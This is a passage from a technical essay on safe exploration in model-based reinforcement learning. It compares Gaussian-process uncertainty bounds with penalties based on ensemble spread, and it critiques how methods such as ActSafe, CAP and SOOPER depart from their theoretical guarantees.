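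1. Uniform coverage places the true next state within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the predicted one. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, its true next value is at most $u_n = v(\mu_n) + L_v\beta_n\sigma_n$.
2. The algorithm checks at every point of a grid that $u_n$ is below the current $v$ by a margin proportional to the grid spacing. The margin takes care of the states between grid points.
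3. If the check succeeds at all grid points with $v \le c$, the region is safe under the true dynamics.
4. The agent collects data only at states and actions in the region with $u_n \le c$, so exploration can't take it outside. New data reduce $\sigma_n$, and $c$ can grow.

Suppose $v$ is 1.0 now, the model predicts 0.8 at the next step, $L_v = 2$ and $\sigma_n = 0.02$. With $\beta_n = 8.1$, the upper bound is 1.12 and the state fails the check, but with $\beta_n = 2$ the bound is 0.88 and the state passes if the grid is fine enough.

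Berkenkamp and colleagues used $\beta_n = 2$ in their experiment because they considered the theoretical intervals too conservative. They acknowledge that this gives a high probability for each state separately, not for all states jointly. A bound that fails at each state with probability 5% fails on average at 500 of 10,000 grid points, and a search for the largest region can favor points where it fails. In their simulation of an inverted pendulum, the estimated region still lay inside the true one after 50 data points, and the pendulum never fell.

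*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) plans a few steps ahead instead of checking a grid. From the current state, the planner computes an ellipsoid that contains every possible next state, then one that contains every state reachable from that ellipsoid, and so on. Each ellipsoid includes an allowance of $\beta_n\sigma_n$ for model error and further allowances for the approximations. The planner accepts a sequence of controllers only if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies inside a known safe region. The agent carries out the first step and plans again. If it finds no acceptable plan, it follows the rest of the old one, which ends in the safe region, where a backup controller takes over.

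By induction, the system satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. The risk does not accumulate because coverage in the theorem is uniform, so one event of probability $1-\delta$ covers every step of every plan. If each step instead had an independent 5% chance of a coverage failure, all 50 steps of a run would be covered only about 8% of the time.

Koller and colleagues also fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 in their pendulum experiments. Exploration worked best with four-step plans. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large for effective exploration. A longer version of the paper, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), adds a cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole under safety constraints.

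### Why a safe start must be assumed

Coverage does not guarantee that the agent has an action it can certify as safe. Suppose a robot half a metre from a wall has no data, and the norm bound allows its next position to differ from a nominal model's prediction by up to one metre. Some plausible dynamics then carry it into the wall whatever it does, even if it tries to stand still. The robot needs data to rule out those dynamics, but it can only collect that data by taking an action it can't certify as safe.

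Every proof here therefore assumes that some safe behaviour is known at the start. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that stabilises the system in a small region. Koller and colleagues assume a backup controller that keeps the system inside a known region, and they acknowledge that finding both is difficult for general systems. In both cases the designer might find the initial behaviour using a rough physical model that is accurate near the target state.

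The starting point also limits what the agent can learn, because the safe region grows only through data collected inside it. If every route to the best policy passes through behaviour that the agent can't certify as safe, it will never find that policy. Replacing the Gaussian process with an ensemble doesn't remove this dependence on the starting point, because newly initialised networks contain no information about which actions are safe.

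### "Well-calibrated" as an assumption

The safety argument of Berkenkamp and colleagues uses only one property of the Gaussian process, uniform coverage. They state this property as an assumption about "a well-calibrated model" and remark that any such model is sufficient for safety. This is good mathematical practice because the theorem then applies to more models. It also makes it very easy to write code in which $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and spread of an ensemble.

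Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, did this with their algorithm H-UCRL. It has no safety constraint. It looks for policies that would earn a high reward under the most favourable plausible dynamics, which it writes as

$$\tilde f(z) = \mu_n(z) + \beta_n \Sigma_n(z)\,\eta(z), \qquad \eta(z) \in [-1,1]^{d_x},$$

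where $\Sigma_n$ contains the standard deviations. The planner chooses $\eta$ as if it were an extra action, so an ordinary planner can solve the problem. The theory assumes uniform coverage, and most of the experiments use ensembles of five networks.

Curi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not calibrated in general, but say that recalibration can make them satisfy the calibration assumption. This overstates what recalibration does, because the standard methods correct only average calibration on held-out data and do not establish uniform coverage.

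For an ensemble, $\beta_n$ would have to be at least the largest ratio of true error to spread over all inputs. In the earlier wall example, the error was 0.4 metres and the spread 0.14, so that input alone requires a $\beta_n$ of at least 2.8. No value is large enough if the spread is zero and the error is not. This happened in the linear model with two weights, where noise had shifted every member's estimate of $w_1$ but the unregularised ensemble had zero spread in it, so multiplying the spread by 8.1 still gives zero. A Gaussian process avoids this because $\sigma_n$ limits the error of every function with a given norm, so a finite factor is always enough if the norm bound is right. No comparable theorem connects the spread of separately trained networks to their error.

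The regret bound for H-UCRL, which limits the total reward lost during learning, requires both coverage and uncertainty that shrinks fast enough as data arrive. Curi and colleagues prove the second condition for Gaussian processes but say it is impossible to prove for general models. The bound also contains $\beta_n$ raised to the power of the episode length, a factor of about 1.2 billion when $\beta_n = 8.1$ and an episode has ten steps.

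The experiments by Curi and colleagues are more encouraging. On a pendulum task with a high penalty on actions, only H-UCRL reliably swung the pendulum up. Thompson sampling, which here followed a single ensemble member for a whole episode, did worse. Curi and colleagues take this as a sign that five members give adequate intervals for one step but not a rich enough posterior over whole trajectories. They infer this from rewards, but an agent can explore well even if its intervals don't cover the true dynamics everywhere. If the ensemble's spread is too small, H-UCRL explores too little and loses reward, whereas the same error in a safety constraint lets the agent exceed its cost limit.

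### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2025) proves a guarantee for the CMDP itself, with a limit on expected total cost, and then builds a deep version for agents that see only images. The guarantee requires a safe set of starting policies, Gaussian noise, a bounded RKHS norm, and dynamics and costs that are Lipschitz continuous with constants $L_f$ and $L_c$.

After each episode, the idealised algorithm computes $P_n(\pi')$, the worst-case cost of each policy $\pi'$ already in the safe set, over all models that have remained plausible so far. It then adds any policy $\pi$ for which $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$ for some such $\pi'$. The distance $D$ limits how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$:

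$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min\{L_c\Delta_t,\, 2C_{\max}\} + T C_{\max} \min\{L_f\Delta_t/\sigma,\, 1\}\right].$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$, $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. The expectation is over trajectories generated by $\pi'$. By uniform coverage, the true cost of $\pi'$ is at most $P_n(\pi')$, so the true cost of $\pi$ is at most $d$. The starting policies are safe by assumption, so by induction every policy the algorithm adds is also safe.

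The allowance is large even for small changes in the actions. For ten steps with $L_c = L_f = C_{\max} = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, changing every action by 0.001 gives $D \approx 1.01$, about a tenth of the largest possible cost.

In its first phase, the algorithm runs whichever safe policy promises to visit the most uncertain states. Later it maximises reward. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent meets the cost limit in every episode. After $n^*$ episodes, its reward is also within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that $H$ expansions of the safe set can reach. The required number satisfies

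$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge \text{constant} \times \frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64, and $\beta_n = 8.1$ contributes a factor of more than 4,000 through the left-hand side. The result proves that learning ends after finitely many episodes, but engineers can't use it to plan how many they will need.

As and colleagues call this algorithm difficult to implement for continuous states and actions. Their practical version accepts a policy if its worst-case cost under the current $\mathcal{Q}_n$ is at most $d$. This rule is still safe under uniform coverage, but computing the worst case requires approximations.

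The ActSafe paper used Gaussian processes on pendulum and cart-pole tasks, running each for ten episodes. The pendulum incurred a cost when its angular speed exceeded 6, with a limit of zero. The cart incurred one when it moved more than 0.5 from the centre, with a limit of 0.75. ActSafe incurred no cost during learning on either task. A version that planned with the mean model alone was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an exploration method without constraints. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

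This is good evidence that pessimism helps, but the code did not use the theorem's $\beta_n$. It simulated several trajectories, drawing each next state from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_n$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n$, and used the one with the highest cost. The chance that a Gaussian draw falls at least 8.1 standard deviations from its mean is below $10^{-14}$, so the simulated trajectories stayed well inside the set the proof considers.

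For images, As and colleagues train an ensemble of recurrent models that compress the images into an internal state and predict how it changes. They replace the worst-case cost with the predicted cost plus $\lambda$ times the ensemble's disagreement. A large enough $\lambda$ would make this a true upper bound, but they tune $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter.

| | Theorem | Gaussian process experiments | Image experiments |
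| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Gaussian process with known kernel and norm bound | Gaussian process | Ensemble of recurrent networks |
| Worst case | All models within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ | Costliest of several sampled trajectories | Predicted cost plus $\lambda$ times the spread |
| Factor on uncertainty | $\beta_n$, derived | 1 | $\lambda$, tuned |
| Safety during learning | Every episode, with probability $1-\delta$ | No cost on two tasks | Far fewer violations than the baselines |

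The safe start changes too. Because As and colleagues consider safety impractical with randomly initialised networks, their agent first collects data for 200 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 4% of the 5 million training steps, during which violations don't count. Afterwards the limit is an expected cost of 25 per episode.

On three navigation tasks in the Safety-Gym benchmark, with ten random seeds each, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the three baseline algorithms, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. In harder versions with sparse rewards, it exceeded the limit once, on one of three tasks.

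Two further experiments help show how much of this safety comes from the ensemble. In the first, As and colleagues kept the starting data the same but replaced their optimiser, which uses a barrier to keep each update away from the constraint, with a more common Lagrangian method. The agent no longer satisfied the constraint throughout learning, so some of the safety in the main results comes from the optimiser. In the second, they trained an agent for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then changed the robot's motor or the floor's damping. Pessimism was crucial for staying safe after the change, though it sometimes reduced reward.

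Vignola and colleagues, whose own method enforces the constraint on each of a finite set of sampled models, conclude that such worst-case heuristics sacrifice the original guarantees. That seems right for the image version, because its results are evidence about those tasks and the theorem's probabilistic guarantee does not cover them.

### What the Gaussian process guarantee takes for granted

The comparison so far overstates the Gaussian process's advantage, because its guarantee depends on a kernel and a norm bound $B$ that the designer rarely knows. Data can show that $B$ is too small but never that it is large enough, because the true function could always have a narrow spike between the observed inputs.

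In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) criticise setting $\beta_n$ to a convenient constant, and their examples include the papers by Berkenkamp and Koller. They argue that a constant can work in practice but loses the guarantees that motivated the use of a Gaussian process. It also has no clear link to the real system, whereas $B$, $R$ and $\delta$ each have a meaning that a designer can debate.

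Their remedy is to replace the maximum information gain, which covers the most informative data possible, with a quantity computed from the data the agent actually has:

$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{\ln\det(K_n + \bar\lambda I) - 2\ln\delta}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\{1, \lambda\}.$$

The bound was tested on 50 random functions, with 10,000 datasets of 50 noisy points drawn for each. With the right kernel, $\beta_{50}$ was between 4.2 and 5.0, and the bound never failed, even with $\delta = 0.1$, so it is still conservative but usable. In a simulated mass-spring-damper system, it gave a controller a 99.9% guarantee of meeting its constraints after 100 samples.

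They then gave the model the wrong kernel, with a length-scale of 0.5 when the true functions had 0.2, so its prior favored functions smoother than the true ones. The table shows how many of the 50 functions fell outside the bound more often than $\delta$ allows.

| Allowed failure rate $\delta$ | Functions that exceeded it, out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 13 |

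The wrong kernel also made the model more confident, lowering $\beta_{50}$ from 4.20 to 3.88 at $\delta = 0.1$. A standard simulation would have missed the problem, because Fiedler and colleagues found no excess failures when they generated the test functions in the more usual way, as random sums of kernel functions.

Assuming too short a length-scale is safer than assuming too long a one. Fiedler and colleagues state that the bound then holds without change, but $B$ may need to increase. For example, a single kernel bump with length-scale 0.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel and about 1.36 under a kernel with length-scale 0.2.

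They also derive a bound that tolerates a limited error in the kernel. This bound contained every function in every repetition of the failed experiment, but its average width was about 95, whereas a function with norm 2, like the one they use as an illustration, always stays between −2 and 2.

A designer who guesses the kernel and $B$ therefore has a guarantee that holds only if the guesses are right. This reduces the Gaussian process's advantage over the ensemble but doesn't remove it, because the Gaussian process interval is valid under an explicit condition that someone who knows the system can dispute. Nobody has stated such a condition for a tuned multiple of ensemble spread.

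Computation is the other obstacle. Exact inference requires factorising the $n \times n$ matrix $K_n + \lambda I$, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. For the 200,000 warm-up steps in ActSafe's image experiments, the matrix would have 40 billion entries and fill about 320 gigabytes. For all 5 million steps, the factorisation would take more than 15,000 times as long. Fiedler and colleagues point out that their bound remains valid if the model uses only a subset of the data, provided the kernel stays fixed. Discarding data widens the intervals, however.

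## Adding ensemble spread to the predicted cost

The image version of ActSafe adds a multiple of the ensemble's spread to the predicted cost. Many deep methods do something similar because simulating one model takes less computation than searching a set of models for the worst case. The penalty also works with any algorithm that can handle a cost. A short argument shows how large the penalty must be to keep the real cost below its limit.

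### The cost simulation lemma

Let $P(s,a)$ be the real distribution of the next state and $\hat P(s,a)$ the model's. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted cost that policy $\pi$ incurs in the real environment from state $s$. Let $W_j$ be the expected discounted cost of an episode in which the model generates the first $j$ transitions and the real environment generates the rest. Then $W_0$ is the real cost $J_c(\pi, P)$, and $W_j$ approaches the model's cost $J_c(\pi, \hat P)$ as $j$ grows.

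$W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition, the one out of $s_j$. Both episodes then continue in the real environment, so

$$W_j - W_{j+1} = \gamma^{j+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s_j,a_j)} V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P(s_j,a_j)} V(s')\Big].$$

Summing over all $j$ cancels everything on the left except $J_c(\pi,P) - J_c(\pi,\hat P)$. If each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, then $V$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The two inner expectations therefore differ by at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between $P$ and $\hat P$, which I will write as $e(s,a)$:

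$$J_c(\pi, P) \le J_c(\pi, \hat P) + \frac{\gamma c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) call this the cost simulation lemma in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and prove it for a more general measure of error. The outer expectation is over the model's rollouts, and the agent can generate as many of these as it needs, so $e$ is the only unknown on the right-hand side.

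With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and an error of 0.01 everywhere, the extra term is 99, which is nearly as useless as the worst-case allowance of Janner and colleagues. But if the error occurs on only 1% of the policy's path and the model is exact elsewhere, the term falls to about 1.

If a penalty $u$ satisfies $u(s,a) \ge e(s,a)$ at every state and action, the agent can plan with the cost $c + \frac{\gamma c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}u$, and any policy that keeps this cost within the limit in the model also meets the limit in the world. This is the uniform coverage condition again, stated for distributions instead of means.

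Total variation can be large even when the model's error is small, since two narrow distributions a millimetre apart can have the maximum distance of 1. A milder penalty of $\gamma L\, m(s,a)$ is enough if $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states and the model predicts the noise correctly but its mean is off by $m(s,a)$. A method that uses $\kappa$ times the spread instead therefore needs $\kappa$ to be at least $\gamma L$ times the largest ratio of $m(s,a)$ to the spread.

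In the earlier wall example, that ratio was 2.8. If each metre closer to the wall adds at most 5 to the future cost, $\kappa$ must be at least $2.8 \times 5 = 14$. Both factors depend on the real dynamics, so the designer usually has to guess $\kappa$.

### Counting visits in a finite problem

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, an agent can bound the model's error by counting. Ma and colleagues' method, CAP, estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency. Its theoretical penalty is

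$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{8\,n(s,a)} \ln\frac{4|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that satisfies the penalised constraint in the model also satisfies the real one. Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/K$ extends the guarantee to all $K$ episodes of training. No ensemble is involved.

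The penalty is too large to use. Ma and colleagues tested CAP on an 8 × 8 grid with four moves, where the agent slips in a random direction 20% of the time. With $\delta = 0.05$, $u$ is about $8.9/\sqrt{n}$. Since a total variation distance cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for a state-action pair until the agent has tried it 80 times. Training had 30 rounds of 500 samples, an average of 59 per pair. The lemma then multiplies $u$ by 99, while the cost limit was 0.1.

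Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalised problem may have no solution at all, and use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ in practice. They adjust $\kappa$ after each episode according to the real cost:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and with large state spaces the cost of a single episode serves as an estimate of $J_c$. The agent becomes more cautious after an episode whose cost exceeds the limit and less cautious after one whose cost is below it. Ma and colleagues describe this as a proportional-integral controller, although the rule as written has only the integral part.

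On 100 randomly generated grids, they counted the training rounds whose policy exceeded the cost limit:

| Weight $\kappa$ | Return | Unsafe rounds out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 10.2 |

The adaptive version had no unsafe round on any grid. Ma and colleagues go too far in saying this validates their theorem, because these runs used a different penalty from the one in the theorem.

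I also doubt that the feedback explains the zero violations. CAP starts from a high value of $\kappa$, such as 10, and halves it until some policy satisfies the penalised constraint. Training on each grid therefore begins with nearly as much caution as the grid permits. If the rule uses the exact cost, a run without violations can only lower $\kappa$ from there. A cautious start fitted to each grid, followed by slow relaxation, probably kept these agents safe.

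The rule can raise $\kappa$ only after an episode has broken the limit. If a policy has a serious accident once in 200 episodes, the rule gets 199 signals to lower $\kappa$ for each signal to raise it. Over a long enough run, the rule pushes the average cost towards the limit, and about half of all episodes would then exceed it if costs vary symmetrically around their average. The whole environment also shares one $\kappa$, so raising it to cover a region where the spread is too small makes the agent more cautious than necessary everywhere else.

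### From MOPO to neural networks

The penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a multiple of $u$ from the reward and trains a policy in the model with MBPO. If $u$ bounds the model's error, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return, by the same argument with the signs reversed. In practice, *MOPO* estimates this error from the learned model's predicted variance.

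The reviewers noticed this substitution, and the meta-review names the resulting mismatch between the theoretical results and the implementation as the most important limitation. It also mentions that the bound is loose, but reports unanimous approval, and NeurIPS accepted the paper.

CAP inherited the mismatch. For environments where the agent observes the state directly, Ma and colleagues train five Gaussian networks as in PETS and set

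$$u(s,a) = \max_i \|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F,$$

where $\Sigma_i$ holds the noise standard deviations that member $i$ predicts and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The members' means do not appear in the formula. In the wall example every member predicted a noise of 0.2 metres, so the penalty is 0.2. It would still be 0.2 if the five predicted distances ranged from 0 to 2 metres instead of 0.8 to 1.2. The penalty measures aleatoric uncertainty. It can stay high forever in a place that the agent knows perfectly but that is noisy, and be low where five confident networks contradict each other.

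Predicted noise can still be useful because it can also rise where the networks fit poorly, as in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues. The simulator behind HalfCheetah, one of CAP's two deep benchmarks, has no random transitions, so any variance the members predict there reflects imperfect fit. However, training does not control these outputs away from the data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline* (2021) found that the ordinary ensemble standard deviation often works better than the penalties then in use.

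CAP's version for images does measure disagreement. It compresses the images into a hidden state and trains five networks on bootstrap samples to predict the next hidden state. The penalty is the variance of their predictions, multiplied by a large constant to bring it to a scale similar to the other version's. This constant is 10,000 in the text but 100,000 in the table of hyperparameters. Because the penalty uses the variance instead of its square root, it falls to a quarter if both the error and the spread halve, although the lemma would allow it to fall only to half. A weight that is right early in training can therefore be too small later.

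CAP's planner also departs from the theorem. On HalfCheetah, it samples 500 sequences of 30 actions and keeps the 50 with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy the penalised constraint. It then fits a new sampling distribution to them, and repeats this process five times. If fewer than 50 sequences satisfy the constraint, it keeps the 50 with the lowest cost instead, so the agent acts even when no sampled sequence satisfies the constraint.

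### What CAP achieved

In HalfCheetah, the cost depends on the robot's speed, and the limit is 152 per episode, half the average cost of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing, the agent sees the track from above and must never skid, so the limit is zero. Episodes last 1,000 steps. The table shows the return at the end of training and the number of training episodes that exceeded the limit.

| Weight $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah return | Violations in 100 episodes | Car-Racing return | Violations in 200 episodes |
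| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 1456.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1092.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 1774.4 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 149.0 |
| 0 | 1588.0 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 184.0 |

CAP compares well with model-free methods. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS and a Lagrangian version of Proximal Policy Optimization needed ten times as many steps to reach similar returns, and they broke the limit in about 20% and 11% of their episodes respectively, against 1.7% for CAP. On Car-Racing, FOCOPS needed five times as many steps to reach a similar return and had 581 violations in 1,000 episodes. The Lagrangian method had only 101 because it learned to stand still.

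Ma and colleagues write that the adaptive weight led to far fewer violations than any fixed one, but a fixed weight of $\kappa = 1$ led to fewer violations than the adaptive weight on both tasks. Its return was lower than the adaptive weight's, by a quarter on HalfCheetah and by more than two thirds on Car-Racing. The adaptive weight also gives some protection to a designer who doesn't know that 1 is a good value. Trying 0.1 first would have led to 70 violations on HalfCheetah.

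The starting values probably explain much of the difference between the two tasks. On HalfCheetah, $\kappa$ began at 1, which is safe when held fixed, and the rule lowered it from there. On Car-Racing, it began at 0.1, which is far too low. With a limit of zero, no episode can fall below the limit, so the rule can only raise $\kappa$, and only after a skid. Adam, the optimiser that applied the rule, rescales its steps, so a severe violation moves $\kappa$ little more than a mild one. At a learning rate of 0.01, raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 1 takes roughly 90 steps, and the agent skidded in 93 episodes.

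These experiments show that a penalty of the right size prevents most violations on HalfCheetah, but not that the penalty has to track model error. A constant margin, such as a limit of 120 instead of 152, would also have slowed the robot, and Ma and colleagues did not include one as a control.

### SOOPER: checking that a safe policy can still take over

CAP is meant to certify the agent's whole plan. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) applies the penalty to an easier problem. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a policy $\hat\pi$ that is known to be safe but performs poorly, such as one trained cautiously in a simulator. Before each action of the new policy, SOOPER checks whether the agent could take that action, switch to $\hat\pi$ for the rest of the episode, and stay within the cost limit.

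The check uses a penalised cost value,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\ \Big|\ s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right],$$

which SOOPER computes from rollouts of the mean model. In the deep version $\sigma_n$ is the spread of the ensemble. Let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost that the agent has already incurred. The new policy's action goes ahead if

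$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Otherwise $\hat\pi$ takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

For example, suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, at a step where $\gamma^t = 0.5$. If the model predicts a further cost of 5 and the penalties add up to 2, the total is $6 + 0.5 \times (5 + 2) = 9.5$ and the action goes ahead. If the penalties add up to 4, the total is 10.5, which exceeds the limit, so $\hat\pi$ takes over.

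The new policy trains on simulated rollouts that end wherever this check would fail. At that point it receives a cautious estimate of the reward that $\hat\pi$ would still earn, so it learns to avoid handing over to $\hat\pi$ whenever it can safely earn more. Training this way turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The training objective also includes a bonus proportional to $\|\sigma_n\|$, which encourages the agent to explore unfamiliar states. Where the spread is too small, the agent has less reason to explore and is less protected if it does.

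Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They assume uniform coverage, a bounded RKHS norm, Lipschitz continuity and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, as well as a safe $\hat\pi$. The weight must be

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of $c_{\max}$ and a bound on the kernel, and $\beta$ is the factor from the Gaussian process bound. They also show that the average loss of reward per episode, compared with the best safe policy, tends to zero if the information gain grows slowly enough.

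The formula is a version of the cost simulation lemma. The true mean of the next state lies within $\beta\|\sigma_n\|$ of the prediction. Dividing by $\sigma$ turns this distance into a difference between probability distributions, and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the cost that may be incurred in later steps.

### The size of the theoretical weight

With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state dimensions, $\beta = 3$, a noise of 0.1 and $\bar C = 1$,

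$$\lambda = 99 \times \frac{3 \times 3}{0.1} = 8{,}910.$$

A spread of 0.001, one hundredth of the noise, then adds 8.9 to the predicted cost of every step, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. Over a long episode, the discounted penalties add up to 891. With a limit of 10, the average spread would have to be below about 0.00001 for the check to pass at the start of an episode. Reducing the spread that far by averaging repeated observations of a single input would take about 320 million observations. With $\beta = 8.1$, as in the earlier example of a Gaussian process bound, the weight would be about 24,000.

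The weight is this large partly because the proof is loose. Two Gaussians with the same noise $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart have a total variation distance of at most $0.4\Delta/\sigma$. Using this bound in the lemma gives a weight of about 1,190, which is still far too large. With either bound, halving the noise doubles the weight, so the most predictable environments get the largest penalties. The version of the lemma with $L$ avoids this problem. If the future cost changed by at most 50 per unit of distance, a weight of about 150 would be enough, but the designer would have to know that limit.

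If the weight on ensemble spread is too large in SOOPER, the check fails at once and $\hat\pi$ runs the whole episode, so the agent stays safe but learns nothing new. The same mistake can be harmful in CAP, because the planner still acts when it has no acceptable plan.

### A gap in the safety proof

The proof has a problem unrelated to the size of the penalty. It shows that, at each step, the expected cost of taking one more action and then following $\hat\pi$ is below $d$, and it applies this bound to the step at which $\hat\pi$ takes over. But $\hat\pi$ tends to take over just after an unlucky outcome, so a bound on the average over all outcomes no longer applies.

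Suppose the limit is 10 and the model is exactly right. One action has a 5% chance of leading to a state that costs 100, and $\hat\pi$ incurs no cost from any other state. The check gives $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$, so the action is allowed. If the robot avoids the costly state, it has incurred no cost, so the same action passes again at each later step until the robot reaches that state. After 20 steps, the chance of having reached it is 64%. Over a long episode, the expected discounted cost is about 83.

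The argument holds when noise has little effect on cost, because the actual cost is then close to the predicted cost. In general, the check would have to count each accepted risk against the budget even when nothing goes wrong.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested the deep version on five simulated tasks: a cart-pole, a walker, a humanoid, a race car and a navigation task from Safety-Gym. They trained $\hat\pi$ under altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, then trained SOOPER under the true ones. With five random seeds per task, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on every task. It also matched or exceeded the reward of every baseline that stayed safe. SOOPER remained safe even when they broke the assumption of additive Gaussian noise by adding random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from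 −1 to 1.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward while the measured cost stayed within the limit. A further experiment used a prior trained on about ten minutes of driving data instead, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

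It is hard to say how much of this safety the ensemble provides. The text of the paper's appendices gives neither the value of $\lambda$ in these runs nor the number of ensemble members, so I can't compare them directly with the theoretical weight. The value of $\lambda$ was almost certainly far below 8,910, since a weight that large would have left $\hat\pi$ in control, whereas SOOPER clearly improved on $\hat\pi$. One appendix experiment varies $\lambda$ on the cart-pole task to show that safety requires pessimism.

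Wendl and colleagues say that ensemble spread gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice, but they report no comparison of the spread with the model's actual errors. Their evidence is that the agents stayed safe, which is encouraging. However, a good prior policy and a check that switches to it early could also keep the agents safe, even if the spread were a mediocre estimate of uncertainty.

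The priors also depend on such penalties. For the simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained $\hat\pi$ with a cost penalty equal to the disagreement among simulators with different physical parameters. This disagreement is easier to interpret than an ensemble's because the designer chose the range of parameters and can defend it. For the priors from recorded data, they used MOPO with a penalty on both reward and cost, so the theorem's assumption that $\hat\pi$ is safe depends on a learned model's uncertainty estimate.

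The safety results are also averages, with each cost estimate taken over 128 trajectories in simulation or five runs on the real car. The cost of touching a tyre is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could occasionally bump into a tyre at low speed and still stay within a positive cost limit.

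## Requiring the constraint to hold for every member or the worst one

With a penalty, the designer has to guess how much cost a given amount of disagreement should add. The alternative is to simulate the policy separately in each of $M$ plausible models and require the cost limit to hold in all of them:

$$\max_{m=1,\dots,M} J_c(\pi, f_m) \le d.$$

Requiring every member to satisfy the constraint needs no weight $\kappa$, because each simulation already produces a result in units of cost. A policy that passes is safe if at least one model predicts a cost no lower than the true cost, even if the models are wrong about everything else.

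### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose a robot drives beside a wall for 20 steps. Each step closer than 0.5 metres adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 10. Five ensemble members each predict a constant distance from the wall. The penalised cost below is the members' average cost plus 14 times the spread for every step. The weight of 14 comes from the earlier wall example.

| Route | Predicted distances (metres) | Spread | Penalised cost | Worst member's cost |
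| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 0.71 | 198 | 0 |
| Narrow | 0.49, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55 | 0.02 | 9.6 | 20 |

On the wide route, the members' predictions differ by up to two metres, but none puts the robot in the unsafe zone. The penalty rejects this route and the worst-member rule accepts it. On the narrow route, the predictions differ by at most six centimetres, but one member's put the robot just inside the unsafe zone for the whole drive, so the penalty accepts the route and the worst-member rule rejects it.

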